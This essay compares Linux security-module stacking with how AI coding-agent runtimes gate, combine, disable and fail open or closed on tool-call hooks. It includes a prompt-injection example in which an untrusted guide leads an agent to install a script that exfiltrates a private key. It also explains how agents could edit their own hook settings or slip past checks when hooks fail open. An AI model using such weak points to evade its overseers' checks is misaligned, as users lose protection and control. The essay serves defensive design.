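Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small separate program that must release each consequential action before a tool performs it. Developers add a short wrapper to their tools, about 20 lines in Python, and the process then works like this:

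1. The wrapper sends the gate an identifier for the run, a key that identifies the action, and a note of whether the action needs approval.
2. If it does, the gate holds the action. Other branches can continue with work that does not need the gate.
3. The person's decision reaches the gate with a cryptographic code, so an outsider cannot forge an approval.
4. After an approval, the gate releases the action once and the wrapper performs it. After a rejection, the gate keeps refusing the action, even if the framework submits it again.
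5. If someone cancels the run, the gate refuses any of its actions that it has not already released.

When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with the gate in place, no action leaked. In a separate test on 20 τ-bench tasks, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes, typically delaying each by about a millisecond.

The guarantee depends on complete mediation, so if a developer forgets to wrap a tool, its actions run unchecked. Restricting the tools' network access to the gate makes this mistake visible, because the unwrapped tool fails when it tries to connect to anything else. Shared files and communication between local programs need separate restrictions. The wrapper also blocks actions when it cannot reach the gate, so an outage stops the agent's consequential work.

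The gate's logic is small enough to analyse thoroughly, which was one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. Khan checked it with formal verification and randomised testing and found two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice. The proofs cover a model of that logic, and the evidence that the program matches the model comes from testing.

These results don't require the gate to be outside the framework. *Stop Means Stop* argues that a framework with parallel branches must either make every consequential action wait for the approval, let some run before it, or consult a component that holds each action until there is a decision. Framework developers could build that component themselves. Khan prefers an external gate because one gate can serve several frameworks without waiting for each to be fixed. This is a good practical reason, but it isn't evidence that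 a built-in gate would fail.

### Treating actions as transactions

Sometimes there isn't enough evidence to make a good decision when the agent proposes an action. *Kairos*, published in October 2026, borrows an idea from databases, where a transaction's changes remain provisional until the system either commits or discards them. Its monitor can release an action, refuse it or defer the decision. The paper gives an example:

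1. An agent is setting up a software project and reads an untrusted guide, which tells it to install a script that runs before every commit.
2. Many projects use such scripts, so the policy can neither approve nor refuse it. The monitor defers the decision and keeps the script in a provisional copy of the project.
3. The agent continues working and makes a commit. The script runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outsider, which the policy forbids.
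4. A reviewer examines the record of these events and discards the script.

If the monitor had been forced to decide at the second step, it would have either blocked many legitimate scripts or let this one into the project.

The agent runs inside a small virtual machine. Its file changes go into a separate layer, which leaves the real working folder untouched. Network requests pass through a proxy. If a request would change something on another computer, the proxy can hold it and give the agent a temporary reply. The reviewer must decide on a request for information before the proxy sends it, because the agent needs the real answer.

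Kairos commits an action by applying the file changes and sending the held requests, and aborts it by discarding them. After an abort, it has to tell the agent that the action did not happen, because it can't remove anything from the agent's memory. The reviewer can be a person or a language model, but can decide only deferred actions and cannot overrule a refusal by the policy.

The guarantee that nothing becomes irreversible before its release rests on three assumptions:

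- The monitored channels for files, the network and the user's terminal are the agent's only ways to affect the outside.
- The company that provides the model is not working with the attacker, because traffic to the model passes freely.
- The host computer and the monitor work correctly.

None of this guarantees that the reviewer decides correctly, which the team tested separately. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of tasks when there was no attack, about the same as without the defence. The policy provided most of the security, while deferral kept the agent useful. When the team refused every action that Kairos would have deferred, security hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks.

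Deferral worked less well on tasks where the agent had to revise its plan as it went. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usefulness, but those that continued past two or more kept 62%. In another test, an attacker who rewrote the malicious instructions after each failure succeeded in 8.8% of cases. These attacks worked when the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the reviewer treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

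The benchmarks simulate their tools, so the team connected them to Kairos through an adapter, without the virtual machine. The scores are therefore evidence about the policy, the holding of actions and the reviewer, but not about whether the virtual machine catches every action. In separate measurements, the virtual machine delayed a file operation by about two milliseconds and a network request by about one.

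Kairos and SoundGate both hold an action until there is a decision. SoundGate covers only the tools that developers have routed through it, but they can specify exactly what each action is. Kairos needs no cooperation from the agent and also catches what a script does, but it has to infer an action's purpose from file changes and network requests. Some other transactional systems let an action happen and try to reverse it later, which is possible for a file but not for an email that somebody has read.

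### Tying the decision to the action

In general, a system should tie each decision to an exact action and delay the action's effect until the decision is made. The kernel can often do this with a lock, because a security module returns a decision almost immediately. An agent runtime cannot lock a bank account or a shared calendar for ten minutes while a person decides, so it has to identify the approved action precisely and make sure it performs only that action.

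SoundGate leaves part of this to the developer, who chooses the key that identifies each action. If the key for a refund contains only the order number, the gate can't detect that the amount has changed since the approval. A key computed from all the arguments would change with the amount, so the new refund would need its own decision. If a command runs a script, the key should also cover the script's contents. It could do this with a hash, a short value computed from a file that changes when the file does. Some runtimes already use hashes to decide whether to trust a hook.

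While an action is held, the data the agent used to plan it can also go out of date. *Stop Means Stop* explicitly excludes this problem from its guarantee, since the gate controls when an action happens and doesn't check the data behind it. For example, a transfer that made sense when the agent read the account balance may no longer make sense when a person approves it. Tools that depend on facts that can change should check them again just before acting, or ask the service to refuse the change if the facts are out of date.

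## Running several policies at once

A single action may have to satisfy several policies. A Linux distributor may install one security module while an administrator wants another, and one agent may run hooks from an employer, a project and a plugin. The kernel or the runtime then needs a rule for combining the policies' results.

### The first module in charge

In 2002 Smalley and colleagues called the general problem of combining security policies intractable, meaning that no practical method can predict how any two policies will behave together. Even sensible policies can conflict. One might require a colleague to approve every payment, while another might let only the person making a payment open its record. With both in force, no payment can be approved because the colleague cannot open the record, and the kernel cannot determine which policy should take precedence without information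 about their purposes.

The LSM framework therefore dealt with only one module, the first to load. A later module could register with the first, which decided whether to accept it, when to call it and how to combine their results. This kept the framework simple, but anyone writing a module that could host others had to give it an interface much like LSM's own. James Morris, one of the five developers, argued in a comment on *Stackable security modules* that an interface above LSM could have stronger semantics, so it could define more precisely what a combination of policies meant (Morris, 2004).

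Storage was a more practical obstacle, because LSM gave each kernel object only one security field, and a second module that stored its label there would overwrite the first module's. The developers expected many modules to run alongside the capabilities logic, so they left the capabilities data in its old place in the process record. This wasted some space but let SELinux and the capabilities module run together. Two modules that both needed the field had to find their own way to share it.

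### From hook lists to system calls

*Another LSM stacking approach* (Edge, 2012) explained that most Linux distributions filled the single LSM slot with SELinux or AppArmor, which left no room for smaller modules. Kernel developers worked around the limit by building the capabilities checks into every other module and adding special calls for Yama, a small module that restricts how one program may inspect another.

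Schaufler, who had created the Smack module, led the long effort to replace these workarounds. His 2013 proposal tried to solve everything at once, including how several major modules could label the same network packets. Developers at that year's Linux Security Summit thought it was too complex and asked for something simpler. Edge (2015), in *Progress in security module stacking*, described the 21st version of the simpler patches, which work as follows:

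1. Each module gives the kernel an array of the hooks it uses.
2. The kernel keeps a separate list for each hook. It adds the capabilities function first, then Yama's, then that of one major module.
3. When a request reaches the hook, the kernel calls the functions in that order.
4. It stops at the first refusal. If no function refuses, the request continues.

This design was in the kernel by August 2015. It did not solve the storage problem, which Schaufler called future work "with a delightful set of issues".

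Schaufler's patches in *LSM: Module stacking for SARA and Landlock* (2019) dealt with much of that problem by moving the management of several security fields from the modules into the framework. The framework now allocates the memory for an object and gives each module its own part. The patches also set the order in which modules start and let TOMOYO, previously one of the exclusive major modules, run alongside another.

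Other parts of the kernel still assumed that each object had one label. They often referred to that label by a single number, called a secid, which they could store and use later. Schaufler (2019), in *LSM: Module stacking for AppArmor*, proposed replacing this number with a small array with a slot for each module that needed one. The patch set began with 58 patches because so much kernel code used the number.

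Programs outside the kernel had a similar problem, because the special file from which a program reads its own security label had a format that allowed only one label. Schaufler planned to put several labels in the file, separated by null characters. According to Edge's *Adding system calls for Linux security modules* (2023), Moore rejected this and suggested new system calls. Schaufler wrote three, which list the active modules, read the current process's labels and set one of them. The calls were in the kernel by March 2024, when Moore asked Torvalds to merge a correction to their signatures.

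In June 2025, Linux still had only a limited ability to run several policies at once, and support for arbitrary combinations was in progress (Schaufler 2025, *The State and Direction of LSM Stacking*). The remaining difficulties involved audit record filtering, file integrity checks, and modules that needed the same networking resources. An administrator could add small modules to a major one, but still had to choose between SELinux, Smack and AppArmor.

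### Who needs more than one

Some of the doubts came from LSM developers. Smalley asked in 2019 who would use AppArmor together with another module, and what they would gain that they did not already have. Johansen (2019), in *LSM: Module stacking for AppArmor*, replied that allowing this combination was a step towards making stacking generic, since the existing version limited what new modules could do.

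John Johansen, who maintains AppArmor, also wanted containers to be able to enforce their own policies on hosts that used SELinux or Smack. An Ubuntu computer could already run a container with SUSE, another Linux distribution, and both could enforce their own AppArmor policies. Johansen explained that the host's policy set the limits for the container's.

In a discussion of a SELinux patch, Morris (2019) accepted the case for stacking in containers but had not seen other proposed uses, and was concerned about where stacking was heading. In a comment on *Still waiting for stackable security modules* (2022), he asked who could support AppArmor and SELinux policies for an entire system. Schaufler answered that SELinux's standard policy had developed over 20 years, so it was unfair to expect complete policies for the other modules on the first day.

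Torvalds (2024) made a broader attack that April in *Hardcoded security module suggestion*, which called for a single module, chosen when the kernel is built. The kernel then allowed up to 11 modules on one hook, and in a second message he said the limit was 11 only "because you people cannot agree". The kernel called each module through a pointer. Processors guess where such a call will lead and start work early, and attackers can exploit these guesses to read secret data. One recent demonstration had used a security hook to do this. Torvalds thought stacking was not worth the extra complexity and that few people could be using it.

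In 2001 Torvalds asked for a generic framework because security developers could not agree. He later called letting the security layer support any policy at all "a fundamental design mistake".

In *Hardcoded security module suggestion*, Cook (2024) replied that people had relied on stacking for years. Kernel maintainers did not want a new setting in their code for every security feature, so developers put them in small modules. Stacking had also made the kernel tidier by replacing scattered security calls with one defined mechanism. Cook agreed that the kernel could do without the calls through pointers. Moore said he would not merge a patch set that replaced everything with a single-module approach. Static calls, added in August 2024, replaced the calls through pointers and kept stacking.

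The case for stacking small modules is strong. Codex's original Linux sandbox used Landlock, and stacking lets Landlock work on an Ubuntu computer that already runs AppArmor. *LSM stacking in next for 6.1?* (2022) lists 13 modules proposed since 2016, four of which had entered the kernel, so interest was high even though most proposals failed. There is less evidence that people need two major modules at once, and most of it comes from containers.

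### When the order of checks does not matter

The logic is simple if every module can only refuse. Let D be the set of operations that the kernel's ordinary checks allow, and let A₁ to Aₙ be the sets that each of n modules would allow. An operation goes ahead only if it belongs to all of them:

allowed = D ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Adding a module can remove operations from the permitted set but never add any. The order of the modules does not affect the result, so the kernel can safely stop at the first refusal. Moore defended this guarantee in 2023, and an administrator can rely on it without understanding the other modules' policies.

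However, allowing fewer operations is not always safer. A reader posting as nix (2006), in *Critical Linux security API is still a kludge (Inquirer)*, asked how anyone could be sure that two unrelated sets of restrictions were still secure when combined. Biederman's objection to the user namespace hook gives a reason for doubt. A browser that cannot create a namespace may run web pages with less protection, and the formula does not account for how programs react to a refusal.

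Approvals change the logic. Suppose that P is the set of tool calls a runtime would run without asking, H is the set that at least one hook approves, and R is the set that a hook or a rule refuses. If refusals always win, and leaving aside hooks that ask the user, the calls that run without a prompt are:

(P ∪ H) − R

A new hook that only refuses calls can still only shrink the set of allowed calls. A new hook that approves calls can enlarge it, so an administrator has to examine that hook before adding it. The order of the hooks still does not matter.

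Order starts to matter when a hook keeps a record of earlier commands. Suppose one hook refuses dangerous commands and another allows only ten commands an hour. Under the Linux method, a refused command counts toward the limit only if the counting hook runs before the one that refuses it. The agent may therefore reach its limit sooner when the counting hook runs first.

Running every hook removes this dependence on order, but it also means that one hook can act on a command that another refuses. Anthropic gives the example of one hook that logs shell commands and another that blocks "rm -rf". Both run when Claude tries to delete a folder, so the log contains a command that Claude Code never executed. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on one hook's refusal to prevent another hook's side effects. Similarly, a hook that limits the number of commands would count the refused command toward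 the limit.

### How agent runtimes combine answers

Claude Code starts all matching hooks in parallel and waits for them to finish. If their decisions differ, it applies the most restrictive one, in the order "deny", "defer", "ask", "allow". Even if the result is "allow", a rule that requires asking the user still applies.

Claude Code applies hooks from the user's settings, the project, plugins and the organisation's managed settings together, so a project can add hooks but cannot replace the organisation's. If the same hook appears in several settings files, Claude Code runs it once, but it treats a plugin's copy as a separate hook. A hook that counts calls would therefore run twice for each call if it were installed in both a settings file and a plugin.

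Anthropic documents one case where speed decides the result. Developers who build on Claude Code can have their own program answer permission requests. PermissionRequest hooks then run alongside this program, and the first decision applies. If a hook takes two seconds to refuse a request, the program can approve it first. Developers who want a firm refusal can put it in a permission rule or a PreToolUse hook instead.

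Codex works similarly. OpenAI says Codex loads matching hooks from every source and starts them together, and that hooks from higher-precedence settings do not replace those from lower-precedence ones. When several hooks respond to an approval request, a single "deny" blocks it. If no hook returns "deny", one "allow" is enough to skip the prompt, even if the other hooks gave no decision.

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, also merges hooks from a project, its extensions and personal settings. It uses a different rule when hooks answer a user's prompt themselves, without calling the model. According to GitHub's *Automating with Hooks*, Copilot uses the first response a hook returns and skips the remaining hooks. This works well for canned answers to common questions, but a hook that checks prompts for secrets could miss some if it came later in the list.

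Merging protects an organisation's refusals, but it also lets every source approve calls. A project's hook might approve a call that the user expected to be asked about. Claude Code and Codex both let administrators turn off all hooks except managed ones, which prevents this but also removes any refusals that users or projects have added. A more precise setting would apply LSM's restrictive rule to unmanaged hooks, accepting their refusals but not their approvals.

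### A rewritten argument, in both orders

Hooks that rewrite a call are harder to combine. Imagine a tool that deploys software to a server, with two hooks attached:

- The rewriting hook replaces the word "default" with the server named in the project's settings. In this project, that is "production".
- The checking hook refuses any deployment to "production".

The agent asks to deploy to "default". The result depends on when the checking hook reads the request.

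| How the hooks run | Server name the checking hook reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite, then check | production | The runtime refuses the call |
| Check, then rewrite | default | The software goes to production |
| Both at once, from the original call | default | The software goes to production, unless something checks the new arguments |

Neither hook has a bug, and ranking "deny" above "allow" does not help because the checking hook never returns "deny". A check that runs first can also wrongly refuse a call that the rewriting hook would have made harmless, for example by redirecting a production deployment to a test server.

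Running the hooks in parallel has the same weakness as checking first, because every hook receives the model's original arguments. If two hooks rewrite the same call, the runtime also has to choose between their versions, and often neither is stricter. It could keep the version from the hook listed last in the configuration, but that would discard the other hook's change.

Claude Code handles a related problem in auto mode, where a classifier reviews calls. The classifier has reviewed the model's arguments but not the hook's changes, so Claude Code can deny a call if a hook rewrites it without returning a decision. Claude may then submit the changed call for review. If Claude repeats the changed arguments exactly in its next response, the hook runs again and may still refuse the call, but Claude Code discards any further rewrite, so the arguments that run are the ones the classifier reviewed.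 In the sessions where Anthropic describes this behavior, many command hooks can still change shell commands and file edits without triggering the denial, so it is not a general check on rewrites.

Codex accepts rewritten arguments from a hook only if the hook also returns "allow". A hook that only tidies up a file path therefore has to approve the call too.

The simplest remedy is to finish all rewriting before any check begins. Docker Agent does this by using separate events for rewrites and checks. In a runtime without separate events, a customer can put the rewrite and the check in one script so that the rewrite runs first. This does not help if another team's plugin also rewrites the call.

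### Calling hooks in order of priority

Another option is to run hooks one at a time and pass each result to the next. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, describe this arrangement in EvoTrias, a plugin that uses coding agents to write and improve programs over many rounds. Its hooks keep the agents from reading the code that scores their work. When Claude Code or another host fires an event, the plugin responds as follows:

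1. The host starts a short-lived process and sends it a record of the event.
2. A broker inside this process finds the handlers registered for that event.
3. It calls them from the highest priority to the lowest, and gives each one the previous handler's result.
4. The process returns the final result to the host.

With this method, a developer can give a rewriting handler a higher priority than a checking one, so the check always runs on the new arguments. EvoTrias needs to rewrite arguments because it assigns tasks to its agents through a hook. When the main agent starts another agent, the hook takes the next task number from a list and adds it to the request, so the new agent cannot choose its own task.

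The broker also holds a lock while the handlers run. Several agents may trigger hooks at once, and without the lock two agents could receive the same task number. Using a lock handles shared state more reliably than running hooks in parallel and having each update a file, but agents have to wait their turn.

A denial from any rule overrides any approvals and ends the evaluation. A call that no rule covers goes to the host's ordinary permission procedure. Ai and colleagues conclude that the hooks can only narrow what the host would permit. This is clearly true of denials and of calls that no rule covers, but for approvals it depends on whether the host accepts "allow" in place of a user's answer.

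The priorities also apply only inside EvoTrias. Claude Code runs the plugin's process in parallel with other matching hooks, so even the highest-priority handler cannot receive a change made by another company's plugin. Only the runtime can set an order for all the hooks.

| System | How matching checks run | What happens when answers differ | How sources combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux with stacked modules | In a fixed order, until one refuses | Any refusal wins | Small modules can join one major module |
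| Claude Code | In parallel, and all finish | "Deny", then "defer", "ask" and "allow" | All sources apply, unless an administrator permits only managed hooks |
| Codex | Started together | Any "deny" wins for approval requests | All sources apply, unless an administrator permits only managed hooks |
| EvoTrias | One at a time, by priority | Any denial wins | The broker orders its own handlers but not other plugins' hooks |

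## Loading a policy, switching it off, and what happens when it fails

The rules for combining policies matter only while the policies are running. Over about twenty years, Linux developers made it harder to add or remove a security module on a running system. Agent hooks are still easy to change, and most let an action go ahead if the hook breaks.

### Linux stops loading security modules

Until kernel 2.6.23, root could load and unload security modules in a running kernel, as Tetsuo Handa, who maintains TOMOYO, recalled in 2024. James Morris proposed ending this in 2007 with the patch *security: Convert LSM into a static interface*. Distributors would compile security modules into the kernel, and administrators would set the modules' options at boot. In the patch's description, Morris argued that there was "no safe way to unload an LSM" and that only modules from outside the official kernel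 used the loadable interface. He called many of those modules dangerous and mentioned some that silently took over SELinux's hooks.

A module is hard to unload because kernel objects still carry its labels, and a processor may be in the middle of running one of its functions. Cowan accepted that unloading was unsafe and sometimes froze the kernel. But developers found unloading convenient for debugging because without it they would have to reboot after every change. Morris thought they could test in a small virtual machine, which started about as quickly as a module loaded.

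Other developers objected to losing the ability to load modules. Andreas Gruenbacher argued that unsafe unloading did not make loading unsafe. Most modules have no effect until an administrator loads a policy, so if loading the policy at that stage is safe, loading the module first is just as safe.

Thomas Fricaccia worried about companies that had to run a distributor's standard kernel, because they would be limited to the distributor's choice of module. He attributed this requirement to regulations such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate reporting. Edge, who reported on the dispute that October, found it hard to imagine that the law would let a company load a security module but not rebuild its kernel. Arjan van de Ven, another kernel developer, pointed out that anyone could still compile an outside module into their own kernel.

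Torvalds had applied the patch but was willing to reverse it if people had good reasons to use modules from outside the kernel. Jan Engelhardt offered MultiAdmin, which gives each administrator a separate root identity. A university could use it to let professors manage their students' accounts without full root powers. Morris agreed that this seemed to be a real use, although Edge noted that MultiAdmin might not need to be loadable. Van de Ven suggested a build option that would let each distributor decide, but the static interface stayed.

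Gruenbacher was right that the case against unloading did not justify a ban on loading. The best argument for the static interface came later, when kernel developers wanted to protect the hook tables.

### SELinux loses its off switch

If nobody needs to add or remove hooks after the computer has started, the kernel can make the hook tables read-only. This makes it harder for an attacker who can write to kernel memory to replace a security function.

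Users could switch SELinux off by writing to a special file, as long as they had not yet loaded a policy. This feature existed for computers whose boot software made it hard to change kernel options. To switch SELinux off, the kernel had to remove SELinux's functions from the hook tables, so a kernel built with the feature left the tables writable for every module, not just SELinux.

Moore (2019) proposed phasing out the ability to disable SELinux at runtime. Later kernels would pause for longer and longer whenever somebody used this feature, and the pause eventually reached 15 seconds. The kernel developers also waited for a major distribution to stop depending on it, which Fedora did in *Remove support for SELinux runtime disable*. Moore submitted the final patch in March 2023, and the removal shipped in Linux 6.4 (Phoronix, *SELinux In Linux 6.4 Removes Run-Time Disabling Support*). In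 several years of warnings, Moore had heard of only one user with a problem, on a personal test system, and a start-up option fixed it.

Administrators can still switch SELinux off with that start-up option. The "disabled" setting in SELinux's configuration file now only leaves SELinux without a policy. SELinux may then look as if it is off, but it becomes active if somebody loads a policy.

### The attempt to make TOMOYO loadable

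The static interface still left users dependent on their distributor's choice of modules. In September 2024 Handa proposed letting the kernel load security modules again, arguing that a vendor that enables a module also takes on the work of supporting it. If modules were loadable, another vendor could supply and support one that the distributor had left out. Moore replied that a patch should not complicate LSM unless it benefited the official modules or the kernel in general.

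Handa then added a loading mechanism to TOMOYO alone, and Torvalds merged it while Linux 6.12 was in development. A new build option kept a small part of TOMOYO in the kernel and moved most of its code into a loadable module. Moore (2024), in *TOMOYO's pull request for v6.12*, wrote that he would not have accepted this in a new security module, and Cook wanted the change reverted regardless of its merits for LSM. Torvalds told them he would ["happily revert"](S1) it if that was the consensus.

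Moore (2024), in *[PATCH] tomoyo*, submitted the reversal on 3 October. One objection to the original change was that it set a precedent for letting individual modules set up their own loading mechanisms. Torvalds accepted the reversal in *Merge tag 'lsm-pr-20241004'*, with a note from Moore that agreement was nearly unanimous. Moore also acknowledged that Handa was trying to solve a problem with the distributions, and the reversal did not solve it.

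### BPF LSM

By then the kernel already had another way to change policy while it was running. BPF LSM, added in 2020, is a security module that accepts new rules as small BPF programs. It works as follows:

1. The distributor compiles BPF LSM into the kernel, and the administrator or distributor enables it at start-up.
2. As it starts, BPF LSM registers a function for each LSM hook. These functions have no policy of their own.
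3. Later, a privileged process submits a BPF program for one of the hooks.
4. The kernel's verifier checks that the program will finish and will not access memory improperly.
5. If the program passes, the kernel attaches it to the function for that hook. The program can then refuse requests that reach the hook.

The last step does not change the hook table, so the table can be read-only. Moore's 2023 patch made BPF LSM's table read-only along with those of the other modules. The verifier is also a safeguard that ordinary security modules lack, and those modules have full access to the kernel's memory. The verifier cannot check whether a policy is sensible, so a program can pass and still block something important.

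Loading one of these programs normally requires either the kernel's broad administrative privilege or two narrower privileges, one for BPF and one for performance monitoring. An agent with an ordinary user's rights has none of these privileges, so it cannot load a program or remove one that an administrator loaded.

BPF LSM can still lose a policy if the software that manages it fails. The kernel normally detaches a program when the process that attached it exits, unless that process has pinned the program to a special filesystem. A security product that doesn't pin its programs may stop protecting the computer when it crashes.

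### Who can change an agent's hooks

Adding an agent hook usually requires much less access than root. In Claude Code, anyone who can edit a settings file can add a hook, and the runtime normally picks up the change even during a session. The menu that lists hooks is read-only, so Anthropic tells users to edit the settings directly or ask Claude to do it. The agent may therefore be able to change the hooks that check its own actions.

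Claude Code offers some protection against this. A hook on its ConfigChange event can stop an edited settings file from taking effect during a session, but it cannot block changes to managed settings.

A user can turn off all hooks except managed ones with the "disableAllHooks" setting. It turns off managed hooks only if it is also in the managed settings. A project can reverse the user's choice, because project settings take precedence over user settings. A user cannot disable one hook while keeping it in the configuration.

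Administrators have two ways to restrict where hooks come from:

- The setting "allowManagedHooksOnly" blocks hooks from users, projects and most plugins. Plugins that the administrator has forced on are exempt.
- The setting "strictPluginOnlyCustomization" can block hooks from users and projects but still accept them from plugins. Anthropic's *settings reference* recommends combining it with a list of approved plugin sources.

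Administrators who use managed hooks in Codex should also lock the hooks feature on, so that managed hooks run even for people who have disabled hooks locally. Codex does not distribute the scripts that these hooks run, so the organisation has to install and update them on each computer. A hook cannot check anything if its script is missing.

### When a changed hook waits for review

Hooks can themselves be dangerous because they run code with the user's permissions. Codex requires users to review and trust a hook before it can run, unless the hook is managed. It records this trust with a hash of the hook's definition. If the definition changes, Codex skips the hook until the user has reviewed the new version.

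This protects users from a malicious hook in a project or plugin, but when the skipped hook is a safety check, they lose its protection. Suppose a project has a hook that blocks the deletion of a database, and the team changes its definition to cover backups too. When developers download the change, Codex skips the hook on each computer until its user approves the new definition. Until then, the hook doesn't protect the backups, and it no longer protects the database either.

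Codex warns users at start-up when hooks need review, but a user in a hurry may ignore the warning. Codex could instead keep running the last approved version of the hook, which would require a copy of both the old definition and its script. It could also refuse the calls that the hook would have checked, but then anyone who could change a hook could halt work.

Managed hooks avoid the gap because Codex already treats them as trusted. OpenAI also provides an option to run hooks without the review, intended for automated jobs whose operators have vetted the hooks elsewhere. The review covers the hook's definition, which may just name a script, so organisations should control changes to the script separately.

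Codex does not load a project's hooks until the user has trusted the project's configuration, but it runs user and system hooks either way. An organisation that wants a check to apply in unfamiliar projects therefore should not keep it in the project's hooks.

### What happens when a hook breaks

A serious enough fault in an LSM hook can crash the computer, but the kernel does not have to find a script or contact a server to get the hook's decision. An agent runtime often does, so it needs a rule for what happens when no valid decision comes back. The hook fails open if the runtime then allows the action, and fails closed if the runtime refuses it.

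Claude Code fails open in most cases. A command hook returns a number called an exit code when it finishes. Code 0 means success, and code 2 blocks the tool call. With most other codes, including 1, the call continues unless the hook also printed a valid decision to refuse it. It is easy to use code 1 by mistake when trying to block a call, because programs on Unix-like systems conventionally use it to report failure. Anthropic warns that a hook meant to enforce a policy should use code 2.

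Other common faults have the same result. If somebody mistypes the path to a script, the hook never runs and the tool call continues. If a hook depends on a web service that is offline, the service cannot refuse the call, so the call continues. If a command hook hangs, Claude Code waits for up to ten minutes by default, then cancels the hook and continues with the call. In all these cases the call still has to pass the normal permission procedure, so a prompt or rule may stop it. Claude Code shows an error notice when a script fails to start, but does not block the call.

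Anthropic added an option to change this in version 2.1.295. If a hook has "onFailure" set to "block", Claude Code refuses the tool call when any of the following happens:

- The hook cannot start.
- It returns an exit code other than 0 or 2.
- It reaches its time limit.
- It returns invalid output.
- Its web service is unreachable or reports an error.

To test the option, Anthropic suggests asking Claude to list some files while the script is missing. Claude Code should refuse the command and show the reason. Without the option, the command runs.

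The option works only for hooks that run a command or call a web service, not for hooks that prompt a model or call an MCP tool. It also has no effect on command hooks that run in the background. Anthropic excludes events that fire when an agent tries to finish, because blocking there makes the agent continue. If the hook could not run at all, the agent might never be able to stop.

Some hooks already fail closed by default. When a developer's program supplies a hook through Anthropic's software kit, a timeout blocks the tool call. On Windows computers without Git Bash, which provides a Unix-style shell, some command hooks also block the call when they fail. Installing Git Bash can make such a hook fail open without anyone editing it. Setting the option explicitly prevents this.

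Codex also fails open for some errors. If a PreToolUse hook returns "ask", which Codex does not support, Codex reports that the hook failed and continues with the tool call. But a hook for approval requests fails closed if it returns one of the answers OpenAI has reserved for future use.

A mistake in the configuration of a built-in control forces the same choice. Claude Code can give commands in its sandbox a placeholder instead of a real password or access key. If an administrator's rule for the placeholder is faulty but still identifies the secret, Claude Code blocks access to the secret. If the rule has no valid name or path, Claude Code discards it with a warning. Versions before 2.1.221 discarded every faulty rule. The newer behaviour protects more secrets but can break commands that need them.

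A hook can also be missing without having failed. Claude Code's cloud sessions do not read the settings file on a user's own computer, so they do not run the hooks in it. A skill can come with its own hooks, but if the skill exceeds the session's limit for its source, it runs without them.

### How many agents fail open

agentseam, an open-source library for connecting one check to many agents, publishes a matrix of what each agent's hooks can enforce. It covers 27 agents and 13 events, which makes 351 cells. The last column of the table counts agents at the event before a tool call.

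| Grade | Meaning | Cells | Agents before a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced | The hook can block the action, and blocks it by default if the hook fails | 0 | 0 |
| Enforceable | The hook can block the action and can be set to fail closed | 2 | 1 |
| Best-effort | The hook can block the action but fails open | 46 | 16 |
| Detect | The hook can only observe the action afterwards | 74 | 0 |
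| None | agentseam has no way to connect a check | 229 | 10 |

Cursor is the only enforceable agent in the last column. The total of 229 for "none" includes agents that agentseam does not yet support. Of the ten agents in the last column, only Aider and Zed are there because they have no hooks. The other eight are there because agentseam does not connect to them yet.

Most of the evidence comes from documents. Of the 17 agents that can block a tool call, agentseam fully tested one, Claude Code, and partly tested Codex, Cursor and VS Code Copilot. The grade for Gemini CLI comes from its source code, and the other twelve rely on documentation or a third party's installation. A grade cannot be higher than its evidence supports. A vendor's documentation alone is not enough for "enforced", so an agent that fails closed by default could receive a lower grade.

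Some grades also look out of date. The matrix lists Claude Code as best-effort, based on a test from 7 September 2026, but its "onFailure" option seems to meet the definition of enforceable. Goose and Mistral's Vibe are also listed with a configurable failure mode, but both have the lower grade. The matrix probably understates what a careful administrator can achieve. It is better evidence about the defaults, and none of the four agents that agentseam tested fails closed by default.

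### The cost of failing open or closed

A small failure rate adds up when agents make many calls. Suppose a hook fails open once in every 1,000 calls, at random, and a team's agents make 4,000 calls. On average, four of those calls go unchecked. The chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

So the team has about a 98% chance of at least one unchecked call. Most unchecked calls would be harmless, because the hook would have allowed them anyway. If the hook normally refuses one call in 200, the expected number of unchecked calls it would have refused is only 0.02 (4,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/200).

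This lower figure assumes that failures are unrelated to how dangerous a call is. A script that breaks on long or complicated commands may break on the ones that most need checking. Failures also tend to cluster. A service might work for months and then go offline for an afternoon, leaving every call during that time unchecked.

If the same hook fails closed, the four random failures each block a call instead. The agent can usually retry, and the check will almost always work the second time. A lasting fault is much more disruptive because it blocks every call that the hook covers.

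Even a typing mistake in a hook can lock an entire session. yurukusa's *Hook Exit Codes* warns that a syntax error in a Bash script also produces exit code 2, which Claude Code treats as a refusal. If the hook covers the tools that Claude would use to repair the script, a person has to fix it.

When a guard stops people from working, they have a strong reason to disable it. In Claude Code, the quickest way is to switch off all hooks, including the ones that still work. An administrator can prevent this by making the hooks managed, but then only an administrator can restore normal work, and a faulty update may block everyone in the organisation at once.

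It makes sense to decide separately for each hook whether it should fail open or closed. A script that formats code can fail open, since the worst result is untidy code. A check on payments or on deleting a database should usually fail closed, because an hour's delay does less harm than a mistake nobody can reverse. agentseam also recommends a second check when code enters the project's history or goes through automated testing. That check can catch bad code that a broken hook let through, but it comes too late to stop a payment.

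## Incompatible hook formats and proposals for a common layer

To make a broken hook block an action, an administrator sets "onFailure" to "block" in Claude Code, "failClosed" to true in Cursor and, according to Mistral AI, "strict" to true in Vibe Code. A company whose developers use several agents has to set up and test the same check separately for each one. Linux security projects faced similar duplication in 2001, when each maintained its own kernel patch, and LSM removed part of that duplication.

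### What LSM unified

LSM gave every security module the same hooks, the same place to attach labels and the same way to refuse a request, but the modules' policies remained incompatible. Suppose an administrator wants a web server to read its own pages and nothing else. In SELinux, they label the pages and let the server's process read files with that label. In AppArmor, they write a profile for the server that lists the pages' folder. If somebody moves a page to another folder on the same disk, it normally keeps its SELinux label, but AppArmor applies whatever rule covers the new path. Translating one policy into the other therefore requires knowing the labels on all the files, and the two policies can stop matching when files move.

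Distributions also chose different defaults. Fedora uses SELinux and Ubuntu uses AppArmor, so a software company that wants to supply a policy with its product may have to write two.

Landlock, which entered the kernel in 2021, avoids some of this work by letting an application restrict itself:

1. The application asks the kernel which version of Landlock it supports.
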